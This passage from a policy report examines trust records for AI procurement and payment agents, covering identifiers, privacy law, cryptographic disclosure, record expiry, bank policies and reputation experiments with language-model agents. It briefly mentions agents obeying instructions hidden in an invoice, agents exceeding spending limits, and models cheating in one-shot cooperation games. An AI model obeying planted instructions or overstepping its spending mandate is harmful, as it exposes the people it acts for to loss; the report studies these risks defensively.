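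A complaint that named the supplier's Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) would still be linked to the supplier after the agent's key, prompt or model changed. GLEIF argues that an agent changes too much to have a fixed identity, and suggests keeping a stable identifier and recording the changes alongside it. The record could include when each configuration had authority to act, so that the bank could identify which version overspent.

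Kech (2026), in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, points out that a hardware key can prove which device an agent runs on, but not that the agent represents, for example, a licensed importer in Rotterdam. Kech is GLEIF's chief executive and has an interest in wider use of LEIs.

The mandate has no final format yet, payment firms have no standard way to check it, and GLEIF hasn't settled whether an agent may pass its authority on to sub-agents. Mandates also show only what an agent may do, so someone would still have to keep the record of violations and link it to LEIs.

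#### Shell companies and very large ones

An owner can escape a company's record by setting up another company. If having to do so raised the cost of a new identity in the earlier example from $500 to $1,500, the reset with 51 days of probation would cost $11,700, still less than the complaint's $18,000. An established supplier would also have to replace its contracts, bank accounts and credit history, which could easily make the reset cost more than the complaint, but a shell company set up for fraud has none of these to lose.

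LEI data includes information on which entities own others, so it may connect a new subsidiary to its parent. It may not connect two companies owned directly by the same person, since LEIs identify organisations.

Very large companies have the opposite problem, because a complaint about one of a firm's 5,000 agents is weak evidence about the other 4,999. The bank should compare the firm's violations with its number of transactions and look more closely at agents with a similar configuration.

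#### Individuals and agents without a host

Someone who runs a shopping agent at home usually has no LEI. Friedman and Resnick suggest a "once-in-a-lifetime" pseudonym for such cases. An intermediary issues each person one pseudonym for a particular setting, such as an auction site, without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom.

The cryptography works like an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it inside and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before, then signs the envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet. The applicant removes the sheet and can now show a certified pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen. Some people might still borrow a relative's identity to get a second pseudonym.

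Chan and colleagues note that people who run agents themselves have no hosting company to issue an ID. If banks and shops required one, these people would lose access or have to use a host. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates. But if the service gave a new ID to anyone who asked, people could again easily escape a bad record by starting a new one. Combining the service with once-in-a-lifetime pseudonyms would prevent this, as long as someone checked each applicant's real identity once.

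For payments between companies, GLEIF favours self-hosting because the company keeps control of its own keys. The bank then has to rely on that company to tell it what the agent is running. GLEIF considers it an open problem to prove that an agent is using its authorised configuration at the moment it acts.

### Whether an old record predicts a changed agent

A complaint about the old version is useful to the bank only if it helps predict what the new version will do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that language models are sensitive to small changes in prompt wording, so even a minor edit could make an old record misleading. But a supplier that sets limits carelessly may keep doing so with a better model.

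These are reasons to expect a record to lose some value after a change, but they don't show how much. Liu's dataset doesn't show this either, because it lists agents' owners, services and feedback but not the model or prompt each agent used. Nguyen and Husain replaced an agent's model, but they tested whether their checks detected the swap, not whether the agent's earlier conduct predicted its later conduct.

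An experiment could measure this directly. Researchers would build 600 buying agents from several models, prompts and sets of tools, and give each one 1,000 simulated purchases with spending limits. They would then assign each agent at random to keep its configuration or to get a new model, a reworded prompt or new tools, and run another 1,000 purchases. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

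| Change between rounds | Later violations by agents with a bad record | Later violations by agents with a clean record | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Reworded prompt | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| New tools | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| New model | 4 | 2 | 2 |

In this case, an old record would keep three quarters of its predictive value after a reworded prompt but only a quarter after a change of model. The bank could discount old complaints accordingly.

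Random assignment matters because operators often change an agent just after something goes wrong. Some of those agents were merely unlucky and would have done better in the next round anyway, so without random assignment the change would seem to have caused their improvement.

The researchers should also assign 30 separate teams to write the prompts for 20 agents each and maintain them. If some teams' agents kept breaking limits whichever model they used, that would support attaching violations to the operator. If a team's past violations did not help predict how its agents behaved after a change of model, the bank could still use an LEI to identify whom to sue, but the LEI would be a poor guide to whether the new agent would overspend.

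## Whether violations should be open to everyone

The more reliably a record follows the supplier through changes of key and model, the more harm it can do if the wrong people see it. The wholesaler's complaint could save a bank in another country from a loss, but the supplier's competitors could also learn from it what the supplier buys, from whom and for how much.

### What openness gains and costs

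Anyone who deals with agent 7f3a can use an open record, including a two-person shop that no banking network would admit. Researchers can also study open records, as Xiong and colleagues did to measure suspicious reviews on ERC-8004. The supplier can see the complaint and answer it. If only banks could read it, the supplier might notice that they were holding its payments and never learn why.

Making violations public may reduce customers' privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that time stamps and other details in incident reports could help outsiders identify an agent's users. They also compare agent IDs to the cookies that track people across websites. Businesses that record the IDs they encounter could learn a person's preferences over time, and advertisers or political campaigns could then try to influence that person's agent.

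An open record could also help thieves choose targets. If three merchants report that an agent obeyed instructions hidden in an invoice, a thief who reads the reports knows which agent to target with a similar invoice. The record keeper could reduce this risk by publishing the violation immediately but withholding the method until the supplier has fixed the weakness.

Errors are harder to undo once strangers have copied them, because the wholesaler can correct only its own complaint. Chan and colleagues add that falsely accused users may lack the money or expertise to defend themselves, so an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

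### Three existing registers of misconduct

Records of misconduct already exist in card payments, stockbroking and health care, with different rules about who can read them. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) sets out the rules for MATCH, a list of merchants that have lost their card-processing agreements for reasons such as fraud or excessive disputes. FINRA, the body that oversees US stockbrokers, runs BrokerCheck. The National Practitioner Data Bank is a US government record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions in health care.

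| | MATCH | BrokerCheck | Practitioner Data Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Acquirers (the firms that let merchants accept cards) and approved payment companies | Anyone | Hospitals, licensing boards and certain other bodies; practitioners can see their own entries |
| Who writes entries | Acquirers and approved payment companies | Brokers' firms and regulators | Malpractice insurers, hospitals, licensing boards and others |
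| How long entries last | Five years | Usually until ten years after the broker leaves the industry, longer for some serious cases | Indefinitely, unless someone corrects or withdraws them |
| How the accused can object | Ask the acquirer to have the entry removed | Add a comment, dispute the facts, or seek removal through arbitration and a court | Add a statement, ask the author for a correction, then ask the federal health department for a review |

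None of the three lets strangers write entries. Anyone can read BrokerCheck, so a record can be public and still restrict who writes to it. That restriction would prevent most of the fake reviews on ERC-8004. The Practitioner Data Bank hides names from the public but releases a research file without them. A similar file about agents would support studies of how often they break rules, but it would not have been enough for Xiong and colleagues, who needed wallet addresses to find reviewers with a common funder.

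MATCH also has rules that discourage missing entries. An acquirer must add a merchant within five days of deciding to end the relationship for one of the listed reasons, and must search the list before signing a new merchant. If it fails to do either, Mastercard can penalise it, and it may lose a case brought by the merchant's next acquirer. The wholesaler has no such duty to report the procurement agent.

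A record closed to the public can still be inaccurate or unfair. MATCH searches for names that sound alike, such as "Lee", "Li" and "Leigh", so an acquirer has to confirm that it has found the right person. The list also includes merchant accounts opened with a stolen identity, and the victim may not know about the entry.

Mastercard's rules allow removal only if the firm that made the entry reports that it was a mistake, or if a merchant listed for poor data security proves that it now meets the standard. A merchant that disputes a fraud listing therefore has to persuade the firm that listed it. An acquirer has 30 days to answer a removal request. Acquirers may still accept a listed merchant, but a cautious acquirer has little reason to.

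### When a record about an agent is data about a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects living people, not companies, so it would usually not cover a complaint about a large manufacturer's agent. It would probably cover the same complaint about a self-employed importer's agent, because the agent's number can be traced to one person. A complaint could also contain personal data if it named the finance chief who signed the agent's mandate, or a customer whose address the agent leaked.

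These are inferences about agents, but Europe's privacy regulators have taken a clear position on the underlying identifiers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where they work together, adopted its final guidance on blockchains on 7 July 2026. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), public keys are personal data if someone could reasonably use them to identify a person. Wallet addresses and event logs can be personal data too. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) rejected requests from some respondents to exempt wallet addresses, or to exempt certain public blockchains altogether.

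Whether data are personal can also depend on who holds them. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on coded data that an EU agency had passed to a third party. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that such data may or may not be personal, depending on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. "Agent 8150" might therefore be personal data for the company that bills its owner but not for a bank that can't find out who the owner is. On an open ledger, though, some readers will probably be able to identify the owner. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) reports that the ruling also treats personal opinions as necessarily relating to individuals, so a remark in the complaint might be personal data about the employee who wrote it.

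The European Commission has proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Revisions to GDPR and Other Digital Rules* reports that, under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could identify the person only with disproportionate effort. EU governments removed this test from their draft of 21 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). They were still negotiating in June.

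#### Correction and erasure on an append-only ledger

The GDPR gives people the right to correct inaccurate data about themselves and, in many circumstances, to have data erased. The EDPB accepts that a later entry cancelling an earlier one can sometimes count as a correction, even though the earlier one stays visible. ERC-8004's revocations work this way, but they don't erase anything, and the EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for not erasing data. If the designers did not provide for erasure, complying might mean deleting the whole blockchain.

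The guidance also advises organisations to use a public blockchain only if their purpose requires public access, and to prefer blockchains where an authority decides who takes part. It advises them not to assume that they may keep data for as long as the blockchain exists.

Under ERC-8004, "−15000, spendingLimit, USD" would appear in plain text beside the agent's number, with no expiry date. If the agent belonged to the self-employed importer, this would be hard to reconcile with the guidance. The importer might not know whom to ask for erasure, since nobody runs the ledger. The wholesaler may be responsible because it decided to publish the record. The EDPB thinks the owners of the computers that maintain a public blockchain may also be responsible in some cases, and encourages them to form a legal entity to take on that responsibility.

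If a program on the blockchain automatically refused the importer's agent, the refusal could also fall under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The importer could then contest it and ask for a person to intervene. The EDPB's guidance is the regulators' reading of the law, and a court could disagree with it.

### Credit reporting and defamation law in the United States

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports about individuals that businesses use for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and similar matters. It probably wouldn't cover a score for the supplier's procurement agent, because the supplier is a company. It might cover a score for someone's home shopping agent if a lender used the score to judge the owner.

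The firm selling that score would have to investigate disputes, usually within 30 days, and delete anything it couldn't verify. It would have to leave out most negative information after seven years. It could give reports only to readers with a purpose the Act permits, so it couldn't open them to everyone. These duties are settled law, but applying them to agents' scores is an inference. A ledger that no company runs fits the Act's definition of a reporting agency poorly, though a company that sells scores computed from the ledger fits it better.

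Defamation law protects companies as well as people, so the supplier could sue the wholesaler over a false and damaging claim. Truth is a defence, so the wholesaler should keep the signed contract and order.

Limiting who can read a complaint would not remove the risk of defamation liability. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders*, a credit-reporting agency wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. The report was confidential, but in 1985 the US Supreme Court let a $350,000 defamation award against the agency stand.

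US law generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. A record keeper that only stores other firms' complaints could probably rely on this protection. A trust authority that writes its own accusations probably couldn't, though it might argue that a score is an opinion.

### Putting only a hash on the ledger

A record keeper can store the complaint privately and put only its hash on the public ledger. The hashed data must include random data, known as a salt, or outsiders may be able to guess what the complaint contains. If a short complaint names one of 2,000 importers, one of ten rules and one of the past 365 days, there are 7.3 million possible complaints. Without a salt, a computer that tests a million hashes a second could test them all in about seven seconds.

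With a salt, the procedure looks like this:

1. The wholesaler writes the complaint and generates 32 random bytes.
2. It hashes the two together and puts the result on the ledger.
3. It gives the complaint and the random bytes to a record keeper, which stores them privately.
4. The bank asks the keeper for both, hashes them and compares the result with the ledger.
5. When the complaint expires, the keeper deletes the complaint and the random bytes.

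The hash stays on the ledger, but nobody can connect it to the complaint by guessing. The EDPB still treats the hash as personal data while the salt exists. Deleting the salt helps only if nobody has leaked it or broken the hash function, and a bank that kept its own copy of the salt can still match the hash to the complaint. The EDPB also describes cryptographic commitments, which serve a similar purpose. Once the keeper has deleted the original data and the secret that opens the commitment, the strongest kind hides the contents even from someone with unlimited computing power.

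This design brings back some dependence on one firm, the keeper, which can lose the complaint or refuse to show it but can't alter it unnoticed. If the hash appears under the agent's number, the ledger also reveals that a complaint exists. Ten such hashes could scare away customers even if every complaint was about a late parcel. Leaving the number off would protect the supplier, but the bank would no longer know there was a complaint to ask for.

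### Showing each reader only part of a complaint

The bank needs to know which rule the agent broke, when and by how much, but not which parts the supplier bought. For such cases, Chan and colleagues suggest selective disclosure, in which different parties see different parts of an ID.

The wholesaler can make this possible by hashing each field separately, with a separate salt, and signing the list of hashes:

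| Field | Public | Bank | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule broken: spending limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Date: 26 November | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount over the limit: $15,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Goods and prices | No | No | Yes |
| Names of employees | No | No | Yes |

The bank receives three fields with their salts, hashes each one and checks that the results are in the signed list. It then knows that the wholesaler signed those three fields, although it can't read the other two. The record keeper should decide what each reader sees, because a supplier with that power could hide the amount.

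A reader can still pass on what it has learned, as Chan and colleagues point out. The bank's contract with the keeper could forbid this, but the keeper would have trouble proving who leaked a complaint that 50 banks had read.

### Proving a clean record without revealing an identity

An agent could also prove that it has no recent violations without revealing its identity. It would do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

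An early design, *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials*, lets a service block a user it can't identify. Some other systems relied on a third party that could unmask users after a complaint. The paper argues that losing one's privacy at any time is too harsh a penalty for misbehaviour. In its design, each user has a secret key and attaches a random-looking token to every action. The service lists the tokens from bad actions. At each login, users prove that their keys didn't produce any token on the list, which requires 10,000 checks if the list has 10,000 tokens.

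A successor called PEREA has every user check only the same fixed number of their own most recent actions. If that number were 100, an agent that made 50 purchases a day would escape any complaint filed more than two days after the purchase.

#### How zk-promises works

Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *zk-promises*, remove this limit by having each user keep a private record that others can update. They designed it for moderating anonymous users of sites such as Wikipedia. Here is how it might work for agents:

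1. The supplier registers once. The agent keeps a private record with the date of its last violation, and a public board stores only a cryptographic commitment to that record.
2. With each order, the agent gives the merchant a ticket. The merchant can later use it to report a violation without knowing which agent it belongs to.
3. The wholesaler discovers the overspend and posts its ticket on the board with a report.
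4. The agent checks the board for all its open tickets, finds the report and updates the date in its record. It must prove that it followed the rules, and a serial number stops it from reusing the old version.
5. A new merchant asks for proof that the last violation was more than 30 days ago and that the agent has checked all its tickets in the past 24 hours.

The last condition matters most. Without it, the agent could simply never look for bad news.

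Shih and colleagues measured these costs on an eight-core desktop computer:

| Task | Time for the user (here, the agent) | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Prove good standing and a recent check | 0.32–0.56 seconds | 2.8 milliseconds |
| Check one ticket | 0.54–0.97 seconds | 2.8 milliseconds |
| Do both together | 0.72–1.12 seconds | 2.8 milliseconds |

The proofs are smaller than a kilobyte, and one server handled 268 requests a second. A 30-day rule would need a slightly different program, so its proof size and speed might differ somewhat.

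For a busy agent, the time a check takes depends mainly on how long merchants have to complain. In one mid-sized setting, each extra ticket in a batch added about 0.34 seconds. An agent that makes 50 purchases a day would need about 17 seconds for its daily check if tickets expired after one day, as Shih and colleagues assumed for Wikipedia. If merchants had 30 days to notice an overspend, the agent would have 1,500 open tickets and the check would take nearly nine minutes. A company could easily run a check that long once a day, but not before every purchase.

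#### Where anonymity helps

Anonymous proofs suit small purchases, where the merchant does not need to know who is buying. They are much less useful to the supplier's bank, which is legally required to identify its customers and wants to know whom to hold liable for $40,000. The bank could still accept a proof from a supplier it knows, so the supplier would not have to reveal its dealings with other firms.

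Like a single score, a yes-or-no answer hides how serious a violation was. Shih and colleagues partly solve this by keeping several scores in the private record and letting the service choose how much each one counts. A merchant could ignore late deliveries and ask only about spending limits. But a reader that asks many narrow questions could gradually reconstruct the record, so the system would have to restrict such questions.

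The private record, like any other, lacks violations that nobody reported. Someone must also check that each operator registers only once, as with once-in-a-lifetime pseudonyms.

The software isn't ready for payments. The page for the published code, *Artiifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025), warns that it is full of security vulnerabilities and is only for performance tests. Older anonymous credentials are also hard to revoke on a large scale and to tie to ordinary mobile phones, according to *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023).

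### How long a violation should stay visible

An old complaint is useful for as long as the fault behind it is likely to remain. A wrong limit in a prompt might last a few weeks, while an operator's carelessness might last for years. The table compares faults with a half-life of 90 days to faults with a half-life of two years. It also shows how much a false complaint would cost a supplier that loses $100 of business a day because of it.

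| Entry expires after | Quick-to-fix faults that remain | Slow-to-fix faults that remain | Cost of a false complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 79% | 97% | $3,000 |
| 180 days | 25% | 84% | $18,000 |
| One year | 6% | 71% | $36,500 |
| Five years | Under 0.1% | 18% | $182,500 |

A 30-day limit is too short for either kind of fault, and it would also hide patterns. If an agent overspent every 40 days, the bank would see at most one violation whenever it checked, and a quarter of the time it would see none. With a 180-day limit, it would see four or five.

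Five years, the period that MATCH uses, makes more sense for fraud than for a mistyped limit. It also makes a quick and fair appeal much more important, because a false complaint harms an innocent supplier for about ten times as long as it would with a 180-day limit.

If the record keeper removes complaints after a fixed period, an operator can leave the agent idle and use another until the period ends. It could instead remove a complaint after 1,000 undisputed purchases, but an agent that makes 50 purchases a day would reach that number in 20 days, while one that makes five a week would need almost four years. Requiring both 180 days and 100 undisputed purchases would keep a complaint on the busy agent's record for at least 180 days and on an idle agent's record until it had made the purchases. The operator could still buy the cheapest items available, so the purchases should be similar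 in size to the one that caused the complaint.

Appeals need time limits too. The keeper could mark a complaint as disputed on the day the supplier objects, and hide it if the wholesaler produces no evidence within 30 days. Someone other than the wholesaler should make the final decision.

An expired entry stays on a public ledger, so expiry works only if readers choose to ignore the entry. Deleting the private copy and its salt works better. Anonymous proofs work better still, because a merchant that asks only about the past 30 days never learns about anything older. The system would have to limit how far back merchants could ask, or every merchant might ask about the past ten years.

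### What would favour open or restricted access

A trade association could test this by publishing a randomly chosen half of its members' agents' records and showing the other half only to banks and merchants that had signed a confidentiality agreement. It would then plant overspends in both halves, as in the test for missing entries.

The number of complaints would be especially informative, because wholesalers may report less if competitors can read about their customers. If they reported 60 of 100 planted overspends in the restricted record but only 40 in the public one, opening the record would make it less complete for every reader. If they reported equally often in both, the losses of small merchants without access to the restricted record would be a reason to open it.

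The association should also count attacks. If thieves targeted agents more often after a public complaint about a weakness, it would make sense to restrict at least the details of weaknesses. To measure accuracy, auditors could take 500 genuine complaints from each half and ask both firms in each case for their documents. Fewer uncorrected errors in the public half would suggest that openness helps the accused, provided the two halves started with similar numbers of errors.

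Researchers might not need full access. To test this, the association could plant fake review campaigns, then give one team the complete record and another team a version with codes in place of names and wallet addresses. If the second team found nearly as many of the fakes, research would not be a good reason to publish the suppliers' names.

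## Whether counterparties would use the record and agents would behave better

A trust record protects a bank only if the bank consults it, and in autumn 2026 some large banks moved to block outside agents. On 27 October, Royal Bank of Canada, the country's largest bank, announced that it would block customers from using AI agents for various online banking tasks. TD Bank made a similar announcement on 4 November, as Forster (2026) reports in *The promise and perils of using AI agents for banking*.

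### What banks check now

RBC told its customers that it was concerned about fraud and consumer harm, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). In an internal memo, RBC also said that agents might act in ways customers did not expect and expose the bank to legal liability. 凤凰网's *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg, describes the memo and lists JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Charles Schwab among the firms that had already blocked agents. MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) links the Canadian bans to reports from US banks of unauthorised activity.

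The RBC ban covers personal agents, such as Meta's Muse, that enter a customer's online account. It may not affect a procurement agent that sends a payment request under its own key. Another bank, BMO, has a broader ban. It told The Canadian Press that it does not let AI agents use its digital properties or execute transactions (*Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns*, 2026).

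A trust record would address only part of RBC's concern. It could show which agents had exceeded their instructions, but it would not establish who would pay if one did so again or protect client information that an agent had already read. A bank that refuses every agent also has no reason to use records to distinguish between them.

That policy may become expensive. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) cites Meta's statements that 10 million people in the US downloaded Muse in 40 days and that its purchases averaged more than $200.

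Some payment firms are letting agents in under controlled conditions. Daly describes two pilots:

| | Visa, BILL and Billtrust | Kinexys and Hyundai Card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's job | Pay invoices that the buyer has approved | Keep enough euros in a company account |
| The check | Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol recognises and authenticates the agent | Kinexys verifies the agent's identity and authority, then compares the request with a signed mandate |
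| Possible results | BILL completes the payment | Execute the trade, pass it to a person or refuse |

According to Daly's description, neither pilot involves checking past violations. The Visa pilot is live and lets agents pay without human authentication, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026). The Kinexys test was a simulation between fictional subsidiaries, as 홍 (2026) reports in *AI 혁신 '룰 메이커' 정태영⋯현대카드, 차세대 금융거래 기술 잇단 검증*.

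The test did not include a history check, which makes sense because the two firms planned it together. Kinexys intends to move from one-to-one to one-to-many transactions, where an agent's earlier dealings with others would be more useful.

Birch says a merchant must know which agent placed an order, for whom, and whether that person or company told it to. Registration with a card network establishes the first, he argues, but gives no portable proof of the other two. If the chain of authority begins with a shell company, he adds, the agent's credential can be properly signed and still not identify anyone real behind the order.

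In PYMNTS's *Who's Responsible When AI Agents Go Rogue?* (2026), J.D. Salbego calls for public safety ratings. He runs the security company ClawSecure, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

### Whether a bank may rely on someone else's record

A bank could use an outside record as one input, but it would probably remain responsible for the decision. Raymond Chan, head of enforcement at Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), said it would never accept the excuse that a machine caused a failure of internal controls (The Standard, *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA*, 2026). Chan was talking about banks' own AI, but a bank that blamed a clean trust record for a bad payment would be making much the same excuse.

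Outsourcing rules make it harder for banks to use open ledgers. The HKMA's *Priorities for 2026 and Beyond* include applying new international principles on third-party risk. US regulators told banks in 2023 that using a third party does not reduce their own responsibility, and that they should investigate and monitor the firms they depend on. A trust authority can sign a contract and submit to an audit, but an open ledger has no operator to do either, so a bank might need to hire a firm to read the ledger on its behalf.

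Under model-risk rules, a list of violations is easier for banks to use than a trust score. In the 2011 US guidance, a quantitative method that turns data into estimates counted as a model, and a trust score is such a method. Banks were expected to validate the models they bought as well as those they built. The wholesaler's complaint, with its contract and order, is closer to ordinary evidence, although a rule that automatically refused agents with complaints would also need testing.

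Regulators have not objected to shared information as such. The HKMA promotes information sharing between banks as a defence against fraud, which is a precedent for a record that only banks can read. Hong Kong has also begun to test how banks might identify customers' agents, according to PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests 'Know Your Agent' Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026). But a bank cannot tell from these statements whether it may approve or refuse a payment because of an agent's record.

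Liability rules will affect how much a bank wants the record. When British bank customers are tricked into sending money to a fraudster, the sending and receiving payment firms split the reimbursement equally. IT Brief New Zealand discusses extending this approach to agents. In the earlier example, where 20% of unsafe agents were on record, a query saved the bank $80 on average. If another firm bore half the loss, the query would save the bank only $40, which might not cover a few minutes of an employee's time.

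### Why a firm might keep a violation to itself

The wholesaler gains little by reporting the overspend. It already knows about the agent, its rivals get the warning for free, and the supplier may dispute the complaint or take its business elsewhere.

Suppose there are two merchants. Reporting costs each of them $300 a year in staff time and disputes, and saves the other $1,000 in losses. Each cell shows A's payoff first:

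| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | $700, $700 | −$300, $1,000 |
| A stays silent | $1,000, −$300 | $0, $0 |

Whatever B does, A is $300 better off if it doesn't report. The same is true for B, so neither reports, although each would be $700 better off if both did.

Credit bureaus commonly deal with this by giving their full data only to lenders that contribute. If silent merchants can't read the record, then when B reports, A's payoff from staying silent falls from $1,000 to nothing, and reporting becomes the better choice. But if B stays silent, A still does better by staying silent too. A new record therefore needs a critical mass of members. If each member's reports save every other member $10 a year and membership costs $300 a year, a firm gains by joining only if there are more than 30 other members.

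*Promise Keeping in the Great Society* (Klein, 1992) models how a credit bureau lets lenders trust borrowers they may never meet again. A borrower who deals with each lender once would gain by defaulting if nobody else found out. When later lenders check a shared record, a borrower who defaults once can lose many future loans.

*Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Pagano and Jappelli, 1993) examines when lenders would choose to share information about borrowers. In its model, each lender knows the borrowers in its own town but not those who move in. Lenders have more reason to share when borrowers move often and differ widely in quality, when the market is large and when information technology is cheap. Fear that new competitors will use the information to enter the market gives them less reason to share.

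Agents are like borrowers who move every day, so counterparties have more reason to share information about them. Counterparties also have less reason to fear helping competitors if they share only complaints instead of full histories. A wholesaler that publishes only its complaints warns rivals about bad customers without telling them who the good ones are.

A duty to share doesn't guarantee honest reports. In *Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation*, Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess (2017) studied banks in Argentina that would soon have to show competitors their ratings of borrowers. The banks downgraded good borrowers they wanted to keep. They also upgraded weak borrowers with several lenders, so that the other lenders would not withdraw their money first. A wholesaler that had sold goods to the supplier on credit might hide the overspend for the same reason.

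### Whether shared records have changed conduct before

The clearest evidence comes from lending. In *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification*, Giné, Goldberg and Yang (2012) ran a randomised trial with groups of farmers in Malawi who applied for loans to grow paprika. The lender fingerprinted half of the groups so that defaulters could not easily borrow again under another name. Among the borrowers most likely to default, those in the fingerprinted groups had repaid about 92% of their loans two months after the due date, compared with about 67% in the other groups. Fingerprinting made no difference to repayment among the other borrowers.

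The trial combined a record with an identity that was hard to abandon. ERC-8004 and similar systems don't yet provide such an identity. The trial also suggests that most of the benefit will come from a minority of agents, because the others already keep to their limits.

A study in Guatemala separated the effect of a lender using credit records from the effect of borrowers knowing about it. De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2010), in *The Supply- and Demand-Side Impacts of Credit Market Information*, followed a lender that began using a credit bureau without its borrowers' knowledge. They then arranged for randomly chosen groups of borrowers to learn about the bureau. The lender first gained by choosing borrowers better, and gained more once borrowers understood that other lenders could see their defaults.

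Businesses also seem to respond. *Sharing Information in the Credit Market* (Doblas-Madrid and Minetti, 2013) compared how US firms repaid equipment financing before and after their lenders joined a credit bureau, which the lenders did at different times. Late payments and defaults fell after lenders joined, especially for firms about which little was publicly known.

Musto (2004) studied the reverse in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* US law requires credit bureaus to remove the flag for a personal bankruptcy after ten years. When the flag disappeared, people's credit scores jumped and lenders gave them more cards with higher limits. Later, their scores fell and they defaulted more often than their full records would have predicted. Lenders had evidently been using the flag, and it was still informative after ten years. The result doesn't show that people became less careful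 once the flag was gone, since they might have defaulted simply because they could borrow more.

Online markets are a closer match because buyers and sellers are often strangers. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) had an established dealer sell matched postcards under its usual name and under new ones. Buyers paid 8.1% more under the established name. One or two negative ratings on a new seller's record had no detectable effect on price, so a single complaint may not deter everyone.

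Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) found a stronger response in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*. After an eBay seller's first negative rating, its weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Sellers also received more negative ratings than usual just before they left the site, which suggests that reputation stops restraining sellers who are about to give it up.

But buyers' reactions don't show that sellers improve. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) tested whether they do in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, so buyers could complain without fear of retaliation. Buyers became more satisfied, while sellers left the site no faster than before, so the improvement came from sellers behaving better rather than from bad sellers leaving. The wholesaler may need similar protection, such as a rule that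 lets the supplier answer a complaint but not file one in retaliation.

### Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have begun to test whether language models respond to reputation. In Ren and colleagues' *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), agents met in pairs in three settings, including one that paired investors with trustees. Cooperation collapsed unless the agents used RepuNet, a reputation system in which they rated one another, gossiped and chose partners by reputation. The agents also preferred to pass on good news about others, which would be a problem for a record that depends on complaints.

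In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that Ren's group included altruistic agents from the start. Zhu's team instead told every agent to pursue its own interest. In their main game, one agent can give another a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. The two never meet again, and the giver becomes a receiver in the next round.

Suppose helping costs $1 and gives the receiver $5. An agent that helps pays $1 now and can expect $5 next round. An agent that refuses saves the $1 but gets nothing later if everyone hears about it. With γ as the weight the agent gives to the next round, helping pays if 5γ ≥ 1. In general:

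γ ≥ c/b

One can also read γ as the chance that the agent will still be using the same name next round. If its operator plans to replace the name immediately, γ is close to zero and the record doesn't influence how the agent behaves. Zhu and colleagues also proved that cooperation between purely self-interested agents can't last if everyone knows which round is the last. No agent has a reason to help in that round, so none has a reason to help in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

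When agents could not gossip by posting public messages about how others had treated them, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time and GPT-4o mini 36%. When they could, cooperation rose and persistent cheats gradually lost their partners. Models built for reasoning tended to help when a good reputation benefited them and to refuse when it didn't. Simple good-or-bad labels could not fully replace written messages, which gives some support for showing banks the complaint as well as a score.

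Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, give more reason for caution. They put six models through four games in which each player gains by cheating. Every model cheated when the game was played once with no safeguards. The researchers then compared four remedies:

- playing repeatedly with the same partner
- changing partners each round but showing each player the new partner's history
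- letting a neutral mediator choose the moves
- signing contracts that attach payments to particular moves

Contracts and mediators worked best. Models cooperated much less when their partners changed than when they had a regular partner, even though players could see one another's histories. A bank dealing with a stranger's agent also lacks a regular partner, so this result favours making the supplier pay for violations over relying on the record alone.

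The two studies used different games and gave agents different kinds of information, so they don't directly contradict each other. Missing information could weaken the effect further. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarises 2018 work by Hilbe and colleagues, which found that several well-known reputation rules become unstable when observers have private, noisy and incomplete information. An agent that refuses to deal with a cheat looks like a cheat to anyone who missed the original offence.

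### Effects on the agent and on its operator

In these experiments, the agents read about one another's reputations before they acted. The procurement agent, however, may never see the wholesaler's complaint. Adding an entry to a ledger does not change the agent's model, and an agent that starts each job with the same prompt will repeat the same mistake.

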